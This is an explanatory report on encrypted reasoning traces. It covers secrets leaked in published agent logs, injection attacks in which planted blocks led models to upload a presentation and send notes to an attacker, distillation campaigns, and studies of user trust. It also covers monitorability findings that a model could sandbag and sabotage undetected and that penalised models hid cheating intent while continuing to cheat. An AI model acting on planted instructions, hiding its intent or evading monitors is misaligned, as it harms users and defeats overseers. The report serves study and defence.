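Panfilov and colleagues also collected 6,708 agent sessions that people had posted on GitHub and Hugging Face, which host code, data and models. The sessions contained 315,320 encrypted blocks. The researchers decoded them and used a language model to search the text for private information. They found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys (codes that let a program use an online service).

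Those totals include benchmark runs, in which researchers give an agent an invented person's details to work with. The sessions of real users contained the following:

| Recovered from real users' sessions | Number |
|---|---|
| API keys | 62 |
| Passwords | 33 |
| Access tokens | 24 |
| Private keys | 7 |
| Names | 130 |
| Postal addresses | 36 |
| Personal email addresses | 30 |
| IP addresses | 6 |

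If the study counted the first four rows as credentials and the rest as personal data, real users accounted for about two-thirds of the credentials and just over half of the personal data. Only 0.3% of blocks contained anything private, but sessions averaged 47 blocks, and 4.9% of sessions leaked at least one sensitive item.

In a broader count of private items in the hidden reasoning from real users' sessions, 640 of 704 also appeared in the visible conversation, where anyone could have read them without decoding anything. The other 64 appeared only in the hidden reasoning. Some may have come from the model's memory of the user, and others may have remained after the user deleted them from the visible text.

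Asking the agent to remove private data could make matters worse, because the agent would reread the conversation and list everything it had to remove in its hidden reasoning. In one published session, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex wrote out the API keys it needed to remove before the user's code went public, so the encrypted reasoning block preserved them. The user couldn't see the keys in the block, and could have kept them out of the published log only by deleting the whole block. If the reasoning had been readable, the user could at least have found them.

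Attackers could also hide instructions in encrypted blocks. The researchers added a block containing a hidden instruction to a session in which GPT-5.6 Sol was helping with a presentation. The model wrote a script that made the requested edit and also uploaded the presentation to an outside server. In a longer test, Claude Opus 4.7 continued a research session containing planted blocks and kept sending its notes to the attacker. A user or monitoring program that read only the visible conversation would not have seen the instructions.

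### How the companies responded

Another researcher had already told the three companies in May 2026 that blocks were interchangeable between sessions. By that researcher's account, the companies did not acknowledge "any security implications". Panfilov and colleagues reported their findings to the three companies, and to Microsoft and Hugging Face, before publishing them in August. All three companies acknowledged the report, and afterwards the team could no longer carry out the same attacks.

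The researchers' most thorough proposed fix is for a company to keep the traces on its own servers and give customers only a random reference number. Customers would then have nothing to decode, but the company would have to store everyone's reasoning. A less demanding fix is to tie each block to the user and conversation it came from, so that the server rejects it anywhere else. Anthropic currently takes this approach by checking the conversation and the account. OpenAI removes earlier reasoning when a customer moves to a less capable model, which addresses the weakness that made the recovery so easy.

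The researchers advise anyone who publishes agent logs to delete the encrypted blocks first. Deleting them doesn't protect secrets in logs that others have already copied. Those secrets stay hidden only as long as the companies' servers block attempts to decode them, so a developer who has posted such a log would be wise to replace any password or key the agent handled.

### The July 2026 campaign against OpenAI

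While the researchers were running their tests, someone was exploiting a very similar weakness on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an operation that began in the first week of July. Its operators got OpenAI's models to reproduce encrypted reasoning from other conversations as readable text. OpenAI says they did not break the encryption or get into stored conversations.

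*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that activity was low on July 1 and grew until July 24 and 25, when OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. By July 28 the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it "fully disrupted" the operation that day. Johnson does not say how many traces the operators obtained.

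At the peak, users sent an average of only four of these prompts each. OpenAI would have had trouble spotting that by examining accounts one at a time, which may be why the operators used so many accounts.

OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. It says it doesn't know whether all the activity was related. As Johnson points out, OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution, and it declined to give more details "for security reasons". The attribution may be right, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word for it, and OpenAI competes with Moonshot.

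In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed more about its methods when it accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* lists the kinds of evidence behind its attributions, including matching IP addresses, request details and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors.

Panfilov and colleagues found that when they started Kimi K3's reasoning with a short fragment of recovered Claude reasoning, Kimi's answers became more like Claude's, in some cases almost word for word. This is consistent with such accusations, but Kimi could also have picked up Claude's style from visible answers, without anyone at Moonshot having seen a hidden trace. Joachim Schaeffer, one of the study's researchers, cautioned in The Stack's *Stolen valor* that "there's no proof" that other labs have trained on raw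 reasoning.

OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its signup process, expanded its monitoring and fixed the bug that let users carry encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another. It said that other companies' models had the same weakness and that it had shared information with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

### Why distillers want reasoning

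A student model learns more from an example that includes the reasoning trace, because the final answer alone doesn't show how to reach it. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) described the copying of reasoning as one of the most urgent forms of unauthorized distillation. The group's safety concern is that a competitor may reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards.

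Reported campaigns were large even when they did not involve encrypted blocks. Anthropic counted more than 150,000 exchanges in a campaign it attributes to DeepSeek. Some were aimed at eliciting Claude's reasoning, and others used Claude to grade answers to train another model. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

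The US government has made broader accusations. In an advisory on September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, had obtained billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies stressed that distillation is itself legitimate, and that they objected to coordinated extraction and the misuse of accounts.

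These figures count requests and tokens, most of which may have involved ordinary answers. They show strong demand for the models' output but don't measure how much hidden reasoning anyone obtained.

### OpenAI's new protections

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, describes a combination of model training, safeguards on individual requests, and efforts to detect and stop whole campaigns. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

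OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, well after it had stopped the July campaign. The 54.0% figure suggests that fixing the July weakness left other ways to get at the reasoning, unless the model was tested without some of the protections in the version customers would use.

One of the new protections O'Shei describes ties the reasoning to the messages before it. If a customer edits an earlier message, the server drops all the reasoning that followed, so an attacker can't rewrite the conversation around a piece of reasoning to get the model to explain it.

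The other protection is a program that checks the inputs to tool calls for leaked reasoning before the server sends them out. When a developer builds an agent on OpenAI's API, their own software often runs the tools, so anything the model writes in a tool call reaches them. For example, a model could put its private reasoning into a search query.

An in-house test can show that known attacks work less often than they did, but it shows little about attacks the company didn't think to include, and the companies' response to the May warning shows that they can miss some. The comparison also doesn't show which protection made the difference, because OpenAI introduced several at once. The figures are averages over OpenAI's tests, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), so one kind of attack could succeed more often than the 0.2% average.

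Even so, a drop of this size would matter a lot to a distiller. The 16,000 prompts from the July peak would have produced 8,640 traces at a 54.0% success rate but only 32 at 0.2%, which is far too few to train a useful competitor.

### Copying the skill without the trace

Hiding a model's reasoning trace may not stop a competitor from copying its reasoning ability. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to write plausible reasoning from a question, the target model's answer and, if available, its reasoning summary. They then trained student models on the reconstructed reasoning. One target was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which shows only summaries of its reasoning. A small Llama student scored 52.4% on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, when trained on the reconstructed reasoning, compared with 16.4% when trained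 directly on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers.

That 36-point gap probably overstates how much the student learned from GPT-5.4 mini, because training on short answers can make a model worse. A second student, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 71.2% on the same problems before training and only 61.0% after training on answers from DeepSeek-R1. When trained instead on reasoning reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini, it scored 76.0%, a figure that Panfilov and colleagues cite from the same work. That is about five points higher than its score before training.

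Another comparison gives better evidence that some skill did transfer. Zhang and colleagues used traces from a much weaker open model to teach the reconstruction model what reasoning looks like. Qwen scored 19.7% on JEEBench, a set of difficult science and mathematics problems, after training on the weak model's own traces, and 31.6% after training on the reasoning reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini's output, an improvement the weak model could not have produced alone.

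The researchers also tried their method on DeepSeek-R1, whose real traces are available for comparison. The reconstructed traces were about 81% as long as the real ones. Their word overlap with the real traces, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 52.8 when the reconstruction model had a summary and 49.0 when it had only the question and the answer. Withholding summaries might therefore do little to stop this kind of copying, although Zhang and colleagues think the measure understates how much summaries help.

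OpenAI's research gives it a reason to keep protecting exact traces. It trained student models on programming and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from exact traces did better than those that learned from high-level summaries, even after a small amount of reinforcement learning. O'Shei doesn't report the size of the difference. OpenAI is concerned that the same skills could help someone carry out cyberattacks.

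The two results are compatible, because a summary can be poor training material as it stands and still contain enough for another model to reconstruct a useful trace. OpenAI compared exact traces with summaries, while Zhang and colleagues, for their main result with GPT-5.4 mini, compared reconstructed traces with summaries.

There is more tension between OpenAI's result and *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, September 2026). Javaheri and colleagues argue that tests of distillation defenses usually stop too early, because a real competitor would continue to train the student with reinforcement learning. When they added this step, data that customers can easily get from current APIs improved the student's reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. They conclude that a defense probably won't work if it reveals enough to reconstruct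 the reasoning approximately.

The amount of reinforcement learning may explain the disagreement. OpenAI used only a little, and a student model that gets enough of it may make up for a worse start. The tasks may also matter, since a long security investigation involves many decisions that don't appear in the final report. If these explanations are right, exact traces reduce the training a competitor needs, perhaps by a lot in some fields, but hiding them doesn't stop the competitor from training a model with the same skill.

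### When the attacker wants to know why an agent refused

The distillers wanted to copy a model's skills, while the researchers who studied public logs were looking for secrets. None of them recovered an agent's reasons for stopping and used those reasons to improve the next attack. Panfilov and colleagues mention that exposed traces could reveal how a model decides to refuse, but they didn't test whether this would help an attacker.

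Until the companies fixed the weakness, an attacker could have exploited it cheaply. If a scammer's own copy of the shopping agent had rejected a fake page, and its software had kept the encrypted block on the scammer's computer, the scammer could have decoded the block and read why. Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 long Claude traces would have cost about $720, or roughly seven cents each. Encryption therefore did very little to hide an agent's safety reasoning from someone who had the encrypted block. Nobody has reported an attack of this kind, but a few requests from one account would have been easy to miss.

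The newer protections make hidden reasoning harder to recover, but a scammer may need only one trace. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the scammer would need 500 attempts on average, which a program could make in an afternoon. But an attack that fails once may fail every time, and OpenAI may ban the account before an attempt succeeds. A system that looks for thousands of accounts behaving alike could still overlook one account making a few hundred attempts.

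Reconstruction is much less useful to the scammer than to the distiller. A student model can learn mathematics from any sound solution, whether or not the original model reasoned that way, and Zhang and colleagues don't require their reconstructed traces to match the real ones. The scammer, however, needs to know why this particular agent refused. Given only a fixed refusal, a reconstruction model would produce a guess based on the page, much as the scammer could. It might write a convincing paragraph about the shop's logo when the agent had stopped because of the address.

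So a company can do more to hide an agent's safety reasoning than to hide its skill, if it also controls what the agent tells the user. A reason the agent gave in an ordinary progress update would not count in OpenAI's extraction tests.

The attacker in Kang and colleagues' experiment read only the agent's diagnosis, so it is still unknown how much the full trace would add to the agent's visible messages. A direct test would give one group of attackers the recovered trace and another group only the refusal message, and allow both groups the same number of tries.

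## What users and monitors gain from visible reasoning

A company that hides an agent's reasoning from attackers usually hides it from honest users too, because both use the same product. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, seeing an AI's reasoning or explanations often made people more willing to accept its answers but did not reliably make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Monitors, the people or programs that read an agent's reasoning to catch misbehavior, may need that reasoning more than users do, but a company can give it to them without showing it to users.

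### Trust and well-placed trust

Suppose a shopping agent labels web shops genuine or fake, and half its labels are wrong. If its reasoning persuades the user to accept every label, the user trusts the agent completely and is wrong about half the shops. Trust is well placed to the extent that people accept right answers more often than wrong ones, so an experiment has to measure how often they accept each.

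*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. Explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction.

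Theta's explanations were supporting details written for the reader. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested something closer to the summaries that products show. Its 752 participants played hiring managers. They decided on each candidate, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and could then change their decision. One group read a long version of the model's reasoning, another read a short version, and a third saw only a notice that the AI was thinking.

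For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted more than either of the other two. They knew the AI didn't have this rating, so they had good reason to overrule it more often.

Participants did disagree with the AI, but less often if they had seen its reasoning. They agreed with it on 77.3% of these candidates without reasoning, 81.3% with the short version and 81.7% with the long one. The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the group without reasoning and by 15.0 points in the group with the long version. Some of the difference between these gains may come from the first half, when deferring to the AI was sensible and reasoning made people slightly more accurate to begin with.

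Users often know something the agent doesn't. The customer in Guardio's pet-shop scenario did not remember buying anything, which was a good reason to distrust the invoice. If the browser had explained at length why the page looked genuine, the customer might have trusted their own memory less.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, included raw traces in their comparison. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong. The last column of the table subtracts the second percentage from the first, as a simple measure of well-placed trust.

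| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are "persuasive but not informative". Their results look more favorable to traces than that, since people who saw one accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. But the experiment is too small to show whether traces helped. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, and the trace's advantage over a bare answer in the last column is 14.8 points, with a rough 95% range of −4 to 34.

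It does suggest that people are poor judges of which reasoning helps them. Participants called 56.5% of the traces helpful, compared with 83.0% of the one-sided arguments. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 36% of the time when they found it unhelpful. Their judgments were less accurate when they found the trace helpful (56% correct) than when they found it unhelpful (67%).

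People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a similar result from an exploratory analysis, in which people who saw a model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model's own guess was wrong. An agent could give both sides in its warnings, for example by writing that a page's logo looks right but its address does not. But an attacker who read the warning would also learn which parts of the page had passed the agent's checks.

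Visible reasoning can improve how users perceive a chatbot. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot, and those who saw no "thinking" described the chatbot as less warm and less engaged. A company might therefore want to display reasoning even if it doesn't help anyone check an answer.

Raw traces may not be the best way to show users a model's reasoning. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found DeepSeek-R1's traces harder to interpret than correct traces generated by a conventional program. *ReTrace* (2025) compared a raw trace with two visual displays of the same reasoning. Readers of the raw trace judged 17 of 18 answers correctly, which left little room for the displays to do better. Some participants became more doubtful when they saw repeated hesitation and self-checking in the trace, but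 most said that understanding the reasoning made them more confident.

### Flaws and doubts in the text

Visible reasoning could still help if people noticed when it was bad. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 people one piece of reasoning each about whether the behavior in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest contained one planted flaw. Participants reported an error 69.0% of the time when the reasoning contradicted itself, 66.3% when it included an invented detail, and 39.4% when it left out an important step. They also reported an error 15.5% of the time when the reasoning was sound, so some of the correct reports were probably guesses.

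In the experiment, a confident tone made people less likely to report an error but did not change how much they said they trusted the system. Every participant saw some reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better with none.

The low rate for omissions is a problem for someone supervising an agent. Suppose the shopping agent writes a careful paragraph about a page's logo and returns policy but never checks the address. Every sentence the user reads may be true, so to catch the mistake the user has to think of the missing check, and a user who can do that reliably may not need the agent's explanation.

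An agent could also flag its own uncertainty. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people eight hard medical questions and showed them an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw the most uncertain words shaded, and the rest saw no measure of uncertainty.

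The shaded words made people agree with the AI more, presumably the opposite of what a designer would want. The scores for each step made people less likely to check the answer elsewhere, such as by searching the web. Nothing reliably improved accuracy, though Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard. A display of doubt may reassure users that someone has already checked the answer.

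### Supervising an agent at work

Checking an agent is harder than checking a single answer, because a mistake may be in any of dozens of steps. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used agents for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card. The agents wrote a plan before acting. Participants could easily trust an agent too much when its plan merely looked plausible.

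*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people miss such mistakes. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and lists its steps and reasons. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

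In another task, the agent's log listed three items added to a food order, but the cart contained only two. The participant believed the log. A false log can therefore be worse than no log, because a user without one might have checked the cart.

The second study compared several ways to display a finished task. When the agent's result was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

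In the third study, the researchers added a checklist linked to the ordinary log. Participants judged 37 of 48 results correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one, a negligible difference. But when they wrongly accepted a result, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the old one. Every participant could read the agent's log, so these studies don't show how people would have done without it.

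Many users won't read the reasoning closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports on interviews with software practitioners who use agents. The practitioners used the displayed reasoning to follow what an agent was doing, but several skipped it or gave up because there was too much.

Visible reasoning may help users more when they can act on it. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent whose users could inspect, question and redirect each step. The researchers report that this made users better at verifying the work and changed how they thought about the task. Being able to control the agent may have helped them as much as seeing its reasoning.

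Sometimes users mainly want to know what an agent is about to do. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used an agent called OpenClaw for five common tasks. They regretted handing over a task when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even when they thought the result was good. They most wanted to approve the agent's actions in an email task, with an average rating of 4.65 out of 5. An email preview shows the user what will happen without revealing how the agent decides which pages or messages are suspicious. A company could therefore hide the agent's reasoning and still offer one of the safeguards users want most.

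### Refusals with and without reasons

Studies of refusals have mostly used chatbots and asked people how they felt. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated 3,840 chatbot responses. They imagined making each request for either a harmless or a harmful purpose. They most disliked flat refusals such as "I can't answer that". They rated refusals that gave a reason somewhat higher, especially on how open the chatbot seemed about its decision. Among responses that didn't fully help, they preferred those that gave general information without usable details.

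People liked full help best, even when they were playing someone with a harmful purpose, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to how a refusal should work.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested how long the benefit of giving a reason for a refusal lasts. Their 599 participants rated 18 responses each. In some groups, the AI refused to answer two or four of the questions. It either gave no reason or said briefly that it had found too little information or that its information conflicted. When the AI refused twice, giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four times, giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers less accurate than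 true ones.

These refusals had nothing to do with safety, but the result is relevant to an agent that keeps stopping. Users may forgive an occasional stop if the agent explains it, but lose patience after several, even if it explains each one. The reasons given in the experiment were also very general, much like a fixed warning that a page may be a scam.

No published study appears to have compared what users do after an agent stops and explains why with what they do after it stops silently. This is the most important missing evidence on the user's side. The FORK experiments measured how many legitimate tasks an agent finished after a silent refusal, but the agent's software, not a person, decided how to respond. In the pet-shop case, we don't know how many customers would go on to type in the password themselves. An experiment could have people use an agent on a mix of real and fake shops,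 vary the message it gives when it stops, and count how many people log in to each kind of shop.

### Reasoning that omits the real reason

A user who reads an agent's reasoning carefully can still be misled if the text doesn't describe what drove the decision. The best-known test of this is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published in April 2025. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion or an answer left in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, they concluded that it had used the hint and checked whether its reasoning mentioned it.

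When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 39%. Both models are now old, and these percentages are not estimates for current agents. They also don't mean that most stated reasons are false. The researchers chose situations where a model might leave out something that influenced its answer, and an agent that stops because an address doesn't match may have no similar reason to leave out the mismatch.

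Later findings don't suggest that the problem has gone away. Palod and colleagues cite several studies in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. That finding concerns misbehavior rather than hints, but in both cases the trace leaves out something a reader would want to know.

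A trace that omits the real reason can mislead both users and attackers. Suppose the shopping agent trusts a page because of its trust badge but writes that the returns policy reassured it. The user reads the policy, finds it sensible, and lets the agent log in. On another page, the agent refuses to log in because there is no badge but writes that the returns policy is missing. The attacker adds a policy, and the agent still refuses.

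Unfaithful reasoning is a weak defense, however, because it harms the user more than the attacker. A misled attacker loses a few minutes, knows that the change didn't work and can try something else. A misled user may not learn that the explanation was wrong until the password has been stolen.

Some participants in *ReUseIt* (2025), a study of web agents, asked for a running commentary on what the agent was doing. But the study also found that trust could collapse if an agent misreported its own behavior.

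### What developers lose

The case for showing reasoning to developers is stronger than most of the user studies suggest. A customer reads an explanation once and decides whether to accept the result, while a developer can compare the traces of many runs, change the agent's instructions and check whether the same mistake returns. A trace can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because the developer can test what it suggests.

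O’Shei, who objects to OpenAI's new protections, argues that a reasoning trace is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. If developers can't see the trace, a faulty process may run for longer before anyone notices. Suppose an agent tidying a company's files wrongly concludes that a folder contains only temporary copies, and deletes it ten steps later. A log of the agent's actions would show the deletion, but its reasoning might have revealed the mistake in time to prevent the deletion.

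A summary might reveal the same mistake, but only if the model writing it includes the remark about temporary copies. Some participants in *ReUseIt* wanted to see which options an agent had considered before acting, and a short summary is likely to drop the options the agent rejected. Hidden reasoning can also contain the problem, as when GPT-5.2 Codex copied API keys into an encrypted block.

When reasoning is hidden, developers can make up for some of the loss by recording every tool call, asking the agent for progress updates and requiring approval for deletions. None of the evidence here measures how much they would still miss. O'Shei's argument comes from experience and is plausible, but nobody appears to have compared how long developers take to find the same faults with full traces, with summaries and with neither. Ronacher found that raw traces can also be confusing, so their advantage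 may be smaller than the complaints suggest.

### Keeping reasoning for monitors

A company can hide a model's reasoning from users and still keep it for oversight. *Monitorability* is how well an overseer can detect misbehavior by reading that reasoning. It depends on what the reasoning contains and whether the overseer can read it, not on whether users can.

OpenAI already monitors reasoning without showing customers the raw traces. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring of everything the model does inside the company, including its reasoning. OpenAI also monitors for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. Businesses that would like to run their own monitors have to rely on OpenAI's instead, and OpenAI doesn't know what each business considers a mistake. In the example of the deleted folder, the agent was trying to follow its instructions,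 so a monitor looking for misaligned behavior might not have intervened.

Reasoning traces may even be more useful to monitors if they are hidden from users. Unpolished reasoning may contain offensive remarks, embarrassing speculation or thoughts of breaking a rule. If customers can read it, the company will get complaints and bad publicity, and will be tempted to train the model to write more acceptable reasoning. Because that training rewards the model for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to leave out a bad plan while still pursuing it, and the monitor would then lose its best evidence.

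OpenAI tested the last step of this argument in an experiment it published in March 2025. It penalized a model during training when the model's reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. The experiment shows what such training can do, but not that displaying raw traces would lead a company to train this way, since a company could do either without the other.

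Showing customers a summary, as OpenAI has done since o1, relieves the pressure to polish the original reasoning, because a company can polish the summary instead. But customers then don't see the reasoning that monitors rely on, so they can't tell whether it is becoming less informative.

The main objection to keeping traces for the company's monitors alone is that everyone else has to trust the company's account of what the traces contain. Outside researchers can't look for warning signs the company missed, or check whether it has trained the reasoning to look harmless. Panfilov and colleagues could search hidden reasoning for dangerous material only until the companies blocked their method.

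The Astra overview shows what a company can disclose and what outsiders still can't check. OpenAI reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out certain sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

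OpenAI published this unwelcome result on the day it released the model. It stressed that the findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Together, those two findings leave it unclear whether Astra really misbehaved half as often. If the flags depended partly on incriminating statements in the reasoning, a model that made fewer such statements would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. Outside researchers would need the reasoning traces and a record of the model's actions to tell how much its behavior improved.

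The fall also shows that hiding traces from customers is not enough to keep the traces informative. OpenAI had hidden its models' raw reasoning since 2024 and says preserving monitorability is a core goal of its research, but the newer model was still harder to monitor.

A monitor depends less on the agent's reasoning if it also checks the agent's actions. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reported on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from Astra and called for ways to audit a model's alignment that don't depend on its reasoning. A company could let independent auditors see the raw traces under confidentiality rules. The auditors could then check the company's claims about monitorability without customers, or attackers posing as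 customers, seeing any more than they do now.
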